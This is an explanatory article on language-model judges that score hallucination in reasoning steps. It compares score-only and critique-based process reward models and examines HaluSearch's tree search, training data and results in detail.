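# Generative and critique-based judges of hallucination in language model reasoning steps

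## Reasoning steps, hallucination and the two kinds of judge

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a hard question, most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This improves accuracy on problems with several parts and lets a person or a second program inspect the reasoning. The reasoning often contains false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. To find them, some researchers train a second language model as a judge, which reads the reasoning one step at a time and scores how likely each step is to be hallucinated. The judge can output its score immediately, or it can write a critique first and base the score on it.

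A reasoning step is whatever unit of text the judge scores, and researchers divide the text differently. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a search system called HaluSearch, treats each sentence as a step, as does *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use paragraphs in *ProcessBench*, a test set of mathematical solutions. They found that models break paragraphs erratically, sometimes in the middle of a thought and sometimes only after several inferences, so they had a language model redo the breaks before human experts labelled the solutions. The choice of unit matters because a long unit can contain one false clause among several true ones, but the judge gives it a single score.

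Take an invented example. The question is how many years separate the first Moon landing from the fall of the Berlin Wall, and a model answers in two steps:

1. The first Moon landing was in 1969, and the Berlin Wall fell in 1991.
2. 1991 − 1969 = 20, so 20 years separate the two events.

The final answer is right, but both steps are false. The first is wrong because the Wall fell in 1989, and the second because 1991 minus 1969 is 22. The two errors cancel, so anyone who checks only the answer will pass the faulty reasoning.

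Language models commonly reach right answers through wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to problems from the MATH competition set, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those to problems from two sets that include Olympiad problems. The rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the rates for today's models probably differ.

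### Three kinds of fault

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the text contradicts or invents facts about the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the instructions, from a supplied text or from its own logic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same division. For someone judging single steps, it is more useful to sort the faults by what a judge needs in order to catch them, which gives three kinds. (The step-level detector FG-PRM uses a finer scheme of six types.)

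The first is an invalid inference or calculation, like the subtraction in step 2. The judge can catch it by redoing the work, since the text already contains everything needed. Zheng and colleagues count miscalculations, invalid deductions and misapplied concepts as such errors, along with missing conditions or justifications that a solution needs to be valid.

A step can also conflict with a text supplied with the question. If the user had pasted in an encyclopedia entry that dates the fall of the Wall to 1989, step 1 would contradict it, and a judge could find the error by comparing the two. Without the entry, the same sentence is a false fact, the third kind. The question and the reasoning don't reveal the error, so the judge must have learned the right date in training or look it up.

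A hallucinated step is one whose content is false, unsupported, or in conflict with the question, a given text or earlier steps. Lu and colleagues count a step as hallucinated only if it *introduces* incorrect or unsupported information. If step 2 had read "1991 − 1969 = 22", it would have introduced nothing false, although the answer would have been wrong because of step 1. They separately track whether the reasoning as a whole is in a hallucinated state at a given point. In reasoning by a Llama model, 38.8% of steps introduced a hallucination, while at 59.0% of steps the reasoning so far was in a hallucinated state. For a DeepSeek model the figures were 13.7% and 27.6%. Another language model, Claude 4.5, assigned these labels, and humans checked a sample. The questions were hard enough that the Llama model got 73% of its final answers wrong, so the percentages do not describe everyday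 use, but the gap between the two measures shows how far the effects of one bad step can spread.

False facts can lead to wrong answers even when a question requires little calculation. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied simple factual questions and found that models recall more when they first write down related facts. They then checked each of these facts using a model with web search. Reasoning that contained a false intermediate fact was substantially more likely to end in a false answer. Sometimes the model can state the fact correctly in another context. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model misstates something during its reasoning but gets it right when the same point comes up alone. A judge built on the same model might therefore catch the error, but it usually reads the preceding steps too, and that context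 may lead it to make the same mistake.

### Reward models and the formats they come in

Researchers call these judges reward models. A reward model is trained to score the output of another model, called the policy model. Researchers use the scores either to pick the best of several answers or to train the policy model. An outcome reward model scores only the finished answer, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step.

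*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, did much to popularize process reward models. The team paid people to mark individual steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model picked out better solutions than an outcome reward model did. Human labels on that scale are expensive, so most later work relies on synthetic labels, which a model or a program produces.

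Judges come in three formats. A *classifier judge* is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number instead of text. A *score-only judge* is an ordinary language model trained to produce the score or verdict as its next token, such as "Yes", "No" or a digit from 1 to 5. The probability it gives to that token can serve as a finer-grained score. A *critique-based judge* also generates tokens, but it writes an assessment before the score. The 2023 OpenAI model, which predicted a single token after each step, was a score-only judge.

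Papers use the word "generative" in two senses, one that excludes written critiques and one that includes them, so "generative judges did better" can mean opposite things in two papers. Cheng and colleagues use the narrow sense. Their "generative" reward model outputs only a score, and they contrast it with a "critique-based" one. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a generative process reward model by the single token it predicts. Most other authors use the word for any judge that answers in tokens, with or without a critique. Examples are *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026). *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues,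 2025) goes furthest and makes the critique part of the definition.

| Work | Name for the score-only judge | Name for the critique-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | generative reward model | critique-based reward model |
| Ye and colleagues | generative PRM | CoT verifier |
| Zhang and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | GenRM | GenRM-CoT |
| Rahman and colleagues | PRM | PRM-CoT |
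| Pan and colleagues | generative, probability-based | generative, critique-based |

(PRM stands for process reward model and CoT for chain of thought.)

Here are possible outputs in the two text formats for the Berlin Wall answer, on a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (certain hallucination). Both the answer and the outputs are invented.

| Step | Fault | Score-only output | Critique-based output |
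|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landing in 1969, Wall fell in 1991 | False fact | 4 | The Moon landing date is right. The Wall fell in November 1989, not 1991. Score: 5 |
| 2. 1991 − 1969 = 20 | Wrong calculation | 3 | 1991 − 1969 is 22, not 20. Score: 5 |

A reader can learn from the critique, but not from the score of 4 alone, which half of step 1 is wrong. Writing the critique may also help the judge, though more on step 2 than on step 1. In step 2 the judge can write out the subtraction and compare results, whereas a score-only judge has to do this within the computation that produces one token. Step 1 has nothing to work out, so if the judge learned the wrong date in training, it will write "Both dates are right" and confidently give a score of 1.

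### What each format learns from

Training adjusts a model so that it gives higher probability to the text its trainers want. The measure of failure, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability: it is zero when the model is certain of the desired text and grows as the probability shrinks. Write *y* for the text under judgement, *r* for the score and *c* for the critique. Cheng and colleagues train their score-only judge on the loss

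−log P(r | y)

and their critique-based judge on the loss

−log P(c, r | y) = −log P(c | y) − log P(r | c, y),

averaged in each case over the training examples. The right-hand side of the second line follows from the rule that the probability of two things together is the probability of the first times that of the second given the first. The critique-based judge thus has two jobs, to reproduce the critique and to give the right score once the critique is there.

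Far more of the loss comes from the critique than from the score, because each token in the critique adds its own term. If a critique runs to 150 tokens and the score takes one, the score supplies one of 151 terms, or about 0.7%. Its share of the loss can be somewhat larger, because some tokens are harder to predict than others. If the critique tokens have an average loss of 0.5 and the judge is still guessing evenly among five scores, the score's loss is log 5, or about 1.6, which is roughly 2% of the total. For the score-only judge, the score always accounts for 100% of the loss.

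This is less serious than it looks, because the critique usually determines the score. After the words "1989, not 1991", a score of 5 is close to certain. But the loss gives the token that names the right year the same weight as any other token in the critique, so a judge can lower its loss a good deal by learning to imitate the style of a critique. One remedy is to weight the parts of the loss differently. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues put a factor λ on the score term, which a designer can increase. The loss that Cheng and colleagues give has no such factor.

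There is a second difference, which shows up when the judge is in use. A score-only judge produces its probabilities for all five scores in a single pass. One can take the likeliest score or average over the distribution, and the same text gives the same result each time. A critique-based judge has no such distribution ready to hand. Its overall probability for a score is a sum over all the critiques it might write:

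P(r | y) = Σ P(c | y) · P(r | c, y), summed over every possible *c*.

Summing over every possible critique is infeasible, so in practice the judge writes one critique and scores the step from it, which amounts to estimating the sum from a single sample. Suppose that on step 1 the judge gives the year as 1989 in 60% of its critiques and then assigns a probability of 0.95 that the step is hallucinated. In the other 40% it accepts 1991 and assigns a probability of 0.10. The full sum is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, but a user who samples one critique sees either 0.95 or 0.10.

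Averaging over more sampled critiques brings the estimate closer to the sum. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind average over 32 by default. With the numbers above, that cuts the typical deviation from about 0.42 to about 0.07, but each judgement then requires 32 critiques. Averaging doesn't correct errors that the judge makes consistently, because the average converges on the judge's own probability, which may be wrong. The equation also doesn't imply that the two formats agree, since it holds within one model and a separately trained score-only judge learns its own P(r | y).

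Disagreement among critiques of the same step is a warning sign of a mistaken verdict, but a fairly weak one. Ye and colleagues prompted a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model to critique each of 1,152 human-labelled steps ten times, then tested whether an even split in its verdicts went with a mistaken verdict. Their measure of how evenly the verdicts split scored 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

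### Scoring one text or comparing two

The losses above use pointwise data, in which each training example is one text with one score. In pairwise data, also called preference data, each example is two texts with a label for the better one. In the usual pairwise setup, as Zheng and colleagues describe it in their survey, the judge assigns each text a number *f*, and the probability that text *u* beats text *v* is σ(f(u) − f(v)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the text labeled better beats the other.

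The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of −3 and −5. A judge trained this way learns to rank, but nothing in its training fixes the point at which a text stops being acceptable. This is a problem for judging hallucination, because both candidates can be false. A labeller might reasonably prefer "the Wall fell in 1991" to "the Wall fell in 1961", but the label does not record that both are false. Preferences are easier to collect when people cannot agree on an absolute scale, and a ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers. But a judge needs a threshold to flag a bad step, and pointwise labels supply one. Cheng and colleagues mention "preference data" in their introduction, but their training set consists of single responses scored from 1 to 5, so it is pointwise.

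### Looking back and looking ahead

Whether a reasoning step is wrong and whether the steps after it will go wrong are similar questions that often have different answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "process reward model" for models that judge whether a step already written is correct. It uses "value model" for those that estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from the current point.

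The two get mixed up because of a popular way to make synthetic labels. A program takes the reasoning up to a given step, has a model complete it several times, and counts how many of these completions, or rollouts, reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual versions of the label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both depend on what happens after the step, but researchers often use them to train judges that are supposed to check whether the step is correct given what came before it.

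In the Berlin Wall answer, step 2 already gives the answer of 20, so nearly every rollout from there will repeat it and match the known answer. Step 2 therefore gets a label at or near 1 despite its bad arithmetic. After step 1, most rollouts will subtract correctly and arrive at 22, which is wrong. If one in eight reaches 20 by correcting the date or making a subtraction error, step 1 gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1. With hard labels, a training set would record both steps as correct.

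HaluSearch also uses a forward-looking score. In their prompt, Cheng and colleagues ask for the likelihood of hallucinations "appearing in the continuation of the current answer fragment", from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk). This is a sensible way to choose which of several unfinished answers to extend, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the last sentence was true. Pan and colleagues cite work suggesting that backward-looking and forward-looking scores carry largely independent information, and that a judge trained to give both does better than one that gives only forward-looking scores.

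### How researchers test a judge

In the older test, best-of-N, the policy model writes N answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the tester counts how often the top-scoring answer is correct. If the judge scores individual steps, the tester first combines the step scores into one score per answer. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct, so an answer whose two steps score 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.45. Other researchers use the lowest step score or the last one.

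The natural baseline is self-consistency, a method from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that samples several answers and takes the most common one, without using a judge. This baseline is hard to beat, as Zhang and colleagues found in early trials at Alibaba. They trained three classifier judges and had each choose among eight answers to problems from seven mathematics sets. The judges' choices were right 64.4% to 65.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote.

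A deeper flaw of best-of-N is that it scores only final answers. The Berlin Wall answer would count as a success for any judge that picked it, and a judge that rejected it for its two false steps would get no credit. Zhang and colleagues show how far this can distort a comparison. They trained classifier judges on labels from rollouts, from a language model that checked each step, and from people. In best-of-8, the rollout-trained judge scored 65.9%, the model-trained judge 65.3% and the human-trained judge 64.9%. When the task was to find the wrong step, the order reversed and the gaps widened, with the same judges scoring 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 points. The best-of-8 differences are small enough to be noise, but the differences in finding wrong steps are not, and the human-trained judge led on that task with a training set less than a third the size of the others.

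That second task was ProcessBench. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, written by twelve different language models. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. Three annotators had to agree, out of at most five. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the annotators did not reach this agreement or, in rare cases, because the experts found no error in a solution with a wrong answer. The judge has the same task as the experts. Only the first error counts, because it is often debatable whether later steps that build on it are right or wrong. On the Berlin Wall answer, a judge would have to name step 1, and its verdict on the subtraction would not count.

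The headline figure is an F1 score. In most of machine learning that term refers to a balance of precision and recall, but ProcessBench uses it for the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. For a judge that gets 80% on flawed solutions and 50% on sound ones,

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.80 / 1.30 ≈ 61.5%.

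The ordinary average would be 65%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, increasingly so as they diverge. A judge that approves everything scores 0% on flawed solutions, 100% on sound ones, and 0 overall. One rollout-trained judge in the Alibaba study came close to this, passing 95% of the sound solutions in the hardest collection but finding the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

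ProcessBench was still a standard benchmark at the end of 2025, when Rahman and colleagues used it to compare the two text formats. By then, large reasoning models had little room left to improve on it, as OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 87.9 in 2024 with only a prompt. It remains informative for the smaller, specially trained judges that most of the comparisons involve. Its bigger limitation for studying hallucination is that all 3,400 solutions are mathematical. A high score is evidence that a judge can catch invalid inferences and calculations, but a judge could reach it without being able to recognize factual errors such as a wrong date.

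## HaluSearch: two judges trained to guide the same search

Cheng and colleagues built HaluSearch to make small language models give fewer false answers to factual questions. A model normally writes its answer straight through, so a false sentence near the start can lead to more of them later. HaluSearch has the model write several versions of each sentence and uses a judge's scores to decide which version to continue from. The team trained a score-only judge and a critique-based judge, and ran the same search with each. They published the work in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025, and its results match those in their January 2025 preprint.

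### How the search works

The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through game-playing programs. The question is the root of a tree, every node below it is one sentence, and a path from the root to a last sentence spells out a complete answer. For each node *s* the program keeps a visit count N(s) and a value V(s), which is an average of the scores collected so far. It then repeats four stages:

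1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program looks for the node with the highest V(s) + w·√(ln N(p) / N(s)), where *p* is the node's parent and w is 0.4. The first term favours sentences that have scored well, and the second favours sentences that the program has rarely visited.
2. Expansion. The policy model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
3. Evaluation. From each candidate, the policy model completes the answer five times. The judge scores the five completed answers, and their average, *r*, becomes the candidate's starting value.
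4. Backpropagation. The program passes *r* back up the path to the root. Each node on the way gains one visit, and its value changes from V to (V·N + r) / (N + 1), where N is the old visit count.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if it reaches a finished answer whose score meets a threshold. The program then builds the final answer by starting at the root and taking the highest-valued sentence at each level. A full search produces up to 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 completed answers to one question and calls the judge once for each.

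In the evaluation stage, the judge scores only complete answers, and a sentence's value is the average score of the answers generated from it. HaluSearch thus gets its step scores from a judge that works like an outcome reward model.

The question about the years between the first Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall can show the arithmetic, with invented numbers. Suppose one of the ten first sentences gives the right dates, 1969 and 1989, and the judge scores its five completions 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3 for hallucination, an average of 1.6. Another candidate has the Wall falling in 1991, and its completions average 4.0. A high score means more hallucination, but the program picks high values, so the scores need reversing. Subtracting each average from 6 gives the true sentence a value of 4.4 and the false one 2.0.

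If each candidate counts as one visit, the root has ten. The true sentence then has a selection score of 4.4 + 0.4·√(ln 10) ≈ 5.0, and the false one has 2.6. The program selects the true sentence, and the policy model writes ten possible second sentences. If the first of these averages 3.4, the true sentence's value drops to (4.4 × 1 + 3.4) / 2 = 3.9. If all ten average 4.0, the true sentence ends the round with eleven visits and a value of 4.04, and its selection score falls to 4.04 + 0.4·√(ln 20 / 11) ≈ 4.25. A third candidate with a value of only 3.6 but a single visit now has a score of 3.6 + 0.4·√(ln 20) ≈ 4.29, so the program selects it next.

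This bonus for rarely visited sentences is small on a five-point scale. Even after 200 visits to the root, a sentence with one visit gains only 0.4·√(ln 200) ≈ 0.92, so the bonus alone cannot make up a gap of a full point. The search therefore depends mostly on the judge's scores, which are noisy at first. If a sentence's completions are spread evenly over the five scores, the average score of five completions has a standard error of about 0.63, and a good sentence can easily score below a worse one early on by chance.

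### Which way the scores point

The subtraction from 6 in the example is an assumption, because Cheng and colleagues never describe how they reverse the scores. They define a higher score as more hallucination, yet their selection formula and their final choice of answer both take the highest value. Their algorithm also stops when a finished answer scores at or above the threshold, and they describe such a score as a sign of less hallucination. But in their rule for deciding which sentences need a full search, a high value is a sign of more hallucination. The preprint doesn't explain the reversal either.

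The program almost certainly reverses the scale somewhere. In the published example search, it keeps sentences with a score of 1. A search that maximized hallucination should do worse than the unaided model, but this one did better on all six test sets. The code would show whether the scale is reversed, but in early 2025 the group's public repository, RUCAIBox's *Slow Thinking with LLMs* (2024), linked to the paper without including its code.

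Anyone reproducing the system needs to know how the program reverses the scores. If it rescales them to between 0 and 1, the first-round bonus of 0.6 covers more than half the range, and the search explores far more widely than in the example. The comparison between the two judges is less affected, provided the team used the same conversion for both.

### What the judges learned from

The training questions were 1,000 general-knowledge questions from HaluEval-QA and 500 from TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. The team ran the search on these questions and collected the completed answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then scored each answer for hallucination from 1 to 5. It gave only a score for the score-only judge, but for the critique-based judge it first wrote a detailed critique of the answer's correctness and based its score on that. GPT-4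 had the correct answer in both cases, which makes its scores more reliable but lets its critiques draw on information that the trained judge will not have.

The team removed answers that were worded too similarly and balanced the set so that each score from 1 to 5 was equally common. That left 52,000 examples for the score-only judge and 38,000 for the critique-based one, or about 35 and 25 answers per question. Because the examples cover only 1,500 questions, they can teach a judge what a doubtful answer looks like, but most of the facts it needs must come from the model it was trained from.

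Training on equal numbers of good and bad answers suits a judge that only has to rank answers, but is less suitable for one that applies a fixed threshold. On the hardest test set, the unaided models get at most 5.5% of questions right, so good answers are rare there, and a judge trained on equal numbers will tend to overestimate how likely an answer is to be good.

The paper's "preference data" are thus single scored answers, not comparisons. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), which studies models that read images, uses tree search to build preference data in the usual sense. It also describes itself as the first work to do so against hallucination, which is right only if HaluSearch's scored answers do not count as preference data.

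### The results

Cheng and colleagues generated answers with two policy models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion). For each, they trained both kinds of judge from the policy model itself. They tested the judges on the remaining questions from HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short, very hard factual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with two baselines from the same paper.

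| Method | Llama: HaluEval-QA | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: SimpleQA | Qwen: HaluEval-QA | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no judge | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 5.5 |
| Best of 20 answers, GPT-4 as judge | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 6.0 |
| Search, GPT-4 as judge | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 | 43.69 | 45.07 | 12.5 |
| Search, score-only judge | 42.6 | 45.5 | 7.5 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
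| Search, critique-based judge | 46.2 | 50.0 | 7.85 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 8.5 |

The critique-based judge led to more correct answers than the score-only judge in all six comparisons. The gaps were 3.6, 4.5 and 0.35 points with Llama and 2.4, 10.5 and 2.0 points with Qwen. Search with either trained judge also beat having GPT-4 pick the best of 20 answers, but the search had a large advantage because it could draw on up to 1,000 judged answers.

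The critique-based judge did better than GPT-4 in three of the six columns. The preprint called the GPT-4 judge an upper bound, but the published version drops the phrase. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because, when judging during the search, it gave only a score and was not given the correct answer. The trained judges had learned from scores that GPT-4 produced when it was given the correct answer, on questions from the same collections as two of the three test sets.

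SimpleQA is the exception, since none of the training questions came from it. GPT-4 was the best judge there for both policy models, and the critique-based judge gained little over the score-only one. This would be expected if writing an assessment mainly helps a judge use knowledge it already has. But the SimpleQA scores are so low that the small gaps between judges are weak evidence either way.

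### How much of the gap is due to critiques

The published paper does not give the sizes of the test sets, but they can be guessed from the scores. Nearly all the HaluEval-QA scores are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions, and nearly all the TruthfulQA and SimpleQA scores are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200. If these sizes are right, the gap between two judges has a standard error of about 3.1 points on HaluEval-QA, 5.0 on TruthfulQA and 2.6 on SimpleQA. The 10.5-point gap for Qwen on TruthfulQA is then about 2.1 standard errors, and none of the other five gaps exceeds 1.2.

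A few figures don't fit the inferred test set sizes, and one of them affects the comparison between the judges. The critique-based judge's 7.85% on SimpleQA cannot come from 200 questions. With 200 or fewer questions, only 15 out of 191 rounds to 7.85%, while the score-only judge's 7.5% would be 15 out of 200. If the figures were calculated this way, both judges led to 15 correct answers, and the gain of 0.35 points comes entirely from nine missing questions. GPT-4's 43.69% with Qwen on HaluEval-QA is also impossible with 500 questions. It may be a copying error, because the same system has an identical score on HalluQA, a Chinese test set, where it equals 90 out of 206.

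Still, all six gaps favor critiques. If critiques made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen once in 64 times. The comparisons are not fully independent, since the two policy models presumably answered the same questions. The paper also reports a single result for each judge, so it does not show how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the judges. Critiques probably helped, but the table is too imprecise to show by how much.

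Even if the gap between the judges were reliable, its cause would be unclear, because the judges differed in more than their format. GPT-4 scored one training set directly and the other after writing a critique. If writing the critique made GPT-4's scores more accurate, the critique-based judge learned from better labels and could have done better at test time even if its own critiques contributed nothing. A third judge, trained on GPT-4's post-critique scores with the critiques deleted, would separate the two explanations, but Cheng and colleagues report no such judge. The unequal sizes of the training sets are a smaller worry, since the critique-based judge did better with fewer examples.

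GPT-4 labelled the training data and also graded the final answers against the reference answers. If GPT-4 is too lenient with vague answers, the judges would learn that leniency from its labels, the search would turn up vague answers, and GPT-4 would then mark them correct. Both judges learned from GPT-4, so any such bias probably inflates their lead over methods without a judge more than it affects the gap between them. It could still favour the critique-based judge, which learned GPT-4's reasons as well as its scores. Human grading of even a hundred answers per judge would have helped to check for this bias.

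The table also doesn't measure how well either judge recognizes a hallucinated step. The search only needs the judge to rank answers to the same question, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high would guide it just as well. As in best-of-N, the final grade depends only on the answer. HaluSearch is evidence that critiques can make a judge a better guide for this search on questions that resemble its training data, but these experiments don't test whether critiques make the judge better at locating false steps.

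### A judge trained from the model it judges

Cheng and colleagues call their judges self-evaluation models because each started as a copy of the policy model. This avoids relying on a commercial model such as GPT-4 after training. It also carries a risk, because if the policy model learned a wrong date, so did its copy.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much this kind of closeness reduces the benefit of verification. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from logic puzzles to factual questions, and had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family and answers from models in other families. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a policy model is right 40% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of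 its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.30) ≈ 52% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 12 points. If the judge instead accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain shrinks to about 3 points.

Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another model family. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found the highest gains on mathematical and logical tasks, which suggests that checking helps less on the kind of factual question that HaluSearch addresses.

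These judges were only prompted, whereas HaluSearch's judges were trained on tens of thousands of scores from GPT-4. That training brings in information from outside the policy model and may offset part of the bias. In Self-Refine, one of HaluSearch's baselines, the policy model, with no training as a judge, comments on its answer and then rewrites it. With Llama on HaluEval-QA, this lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 28.2%, while search with the trained critique-based judge raised it to 46.2%. The two methods also differ in that one rewrites an answer and the other selects among many, but the result is still a reason to be wary of self-criticism without training.

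Cheng and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would be to let the Llama judge guide the Qwen model and the Qwen judge guide the Llama model. Self-judging also seems to work comparatively well for models of the generation they used. In the study of 37 models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more from checking themselves than the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, whose gains were minimal, probably because the newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. HaluSearch might therefore gain less with a current reasoning model as both writer and judge.

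Using a judge from another model family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic judges, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Fast and slow modes

Because a full tree search is slow, HaluSearch also trains a switch model to decide when to use it. It calls direct generation "fast thinking" and tree search "slow thinking", terms borrowed from psychology. If the switch predicts from the question that the policy model can handle it without a search, the policy model answers directly. Otherwise the search begins, and at each node the switch decides whether the policy model generates ten candidates for the next sentence or only one.

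The training labels for the switch came from the policy model's own performance. A question counted as needing the search if the model's direct answer was wrong. A sentence counted as needing ten candidates if its value exceeded a threshold, with higher values here meaning more hallucination. Raising the threshold therefore limits the slow mode to the most doubtful sentences.

On HaluEval-QA, HaluSearch answered 42.6% of questions correctly when it always used the slow mode, taking an average of 53.3 seconds per question. With the threshold at 5, the highest setting, it averaged 25.4 seconds and answered 37.6% correctly. The table lists the same 42.6% for Llama with the score-only judge, so the team probably used that judge for this test.

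Cheng and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but it looks larger given that the Llama model scores 35.6% without any search. The full search adds 7 points to that score, while the fastest setting takes half the time and adds 2, losing roughly 70% of the benefit. The fastest setting also scores about the same as choosing the best of 20 answers with GPT-4, which reached 37.8%. These proportions are rough because the test set has perhaps 500 questions.

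The team tried up to 50 candidates per sentence and up to 30 rounds of search, and accuracy rose by less with each increase. They attribute this to the limits of the policy model's knowledge and of the judge's accuracy. A wider search cannot find a fact that the policy model never produces, and it turns up more wrong answers that an inaccurate judge might accept.

### Scoring a sentence by where it leads

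The paper's example search starts from a TruthfulQA question about whether unicorns were easy to catch in medieval times. One candidate for the first sentence, that unicorns were mythical creatures, scored 1 for hallucination. Another, about their roots in mythology and folklore, scored 2, and a plain denial that they were easily caught scored 3. The search continued from the first candidate, added that unicorns were not real animals, and then switched to the fast mode for the conclusion that nobody ever caught one because they don't exist.

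The denial got the worst score of the three, although it isn't literally false. It could easily lead to a continuation that treats unicorns as real but elusive, and other branches of the search described them living in remote forests and mountains. A score of 3 would be harsh for the sentence alone, but it makes sense as a prediction that the continuation will go wrong in this way.

The judge's prompt also calls for a forecast of how likely hallucinations are in the text still to come. This wording doesn't suit the evaluation stage, where the answer is already complete, so the judge presumably learned to assess the completed answer instead. In the fast mode, however, the judge does have to predict where an unfinished answer will lead, because in the published algorithm, when the policy model writes only one candidate sentence, the judge scores it directly, without averaging over completed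 answers.

Language models without special training turn out to be poor at a closely related task. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges' opinions of reasoning steps with the steps' measured effects. They had small Qwen3 models solve 180 mathematics problems several times each. Then, at every step of every solution, they had the same model continue from that point 50 times. Write V for the share of continuations from just before a step that reach the solution's original final answer, and Q for the share from just after it. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

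A = Q − V.

Two steps in one geometry solution show why a step's importance is hard to judge from its text. Both raise the possibility of an error. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error in the position of a point.

Du and colleagues labelled a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed this probability by more than 0.1. Fifty continuations are too few to detect such a change at a single step, so they pooled results across consecutive steps over which the probability stayed level. Only about 2% of the steps in their smallest model's solutions were consequential. That model wrote without an extended thinking phase.

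They then tested whether four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could find the consequential steps. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and the step under review, and let it reason at length before answering. In one version of the test, they had the judge estimate Q at every step and subtracted each estimate from the next to get the step's importance. They graded the resulting ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the consequential steps come near the top. A random ranking scores about equal to the share of consequential steps, here 0.017 to 0.022. The judges scored 0.018 to 0.027, and larger models did no better than small ones.

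Asking for the change directly worked somewhat better, but the best judge reached only 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another, far below the roughly 0.6 that the noise in the labels would allow. Training helped much more. Classifier judges trained on the measured probabilities scored about 0.3 on solutions with a wrong final answer, but at most 0.10 on solutions with a right one. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to success. They also note that many wrong solutions first go wrong in the sentence that states the answer, which is easy for a judge to pick out.

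This is a reason to doubt HaluSearch's fast mode more than its slow one, because in the slow mode the judge reads continuations written by the policy model and doesn't have to predict where a sentence leads. Even for the fast mode, the result does not carry over directly, because HaluSearch's judges were trained and dealt with facts rather than mathematics. The near-chance scores also come from subtracting neighbouring estimates, which magnifies small errors when most steps change almost nothing. HaluSearch only needs a judge that can tell a promising unfinished answer from a hopeless one, and a judge could do that and still fail this test.

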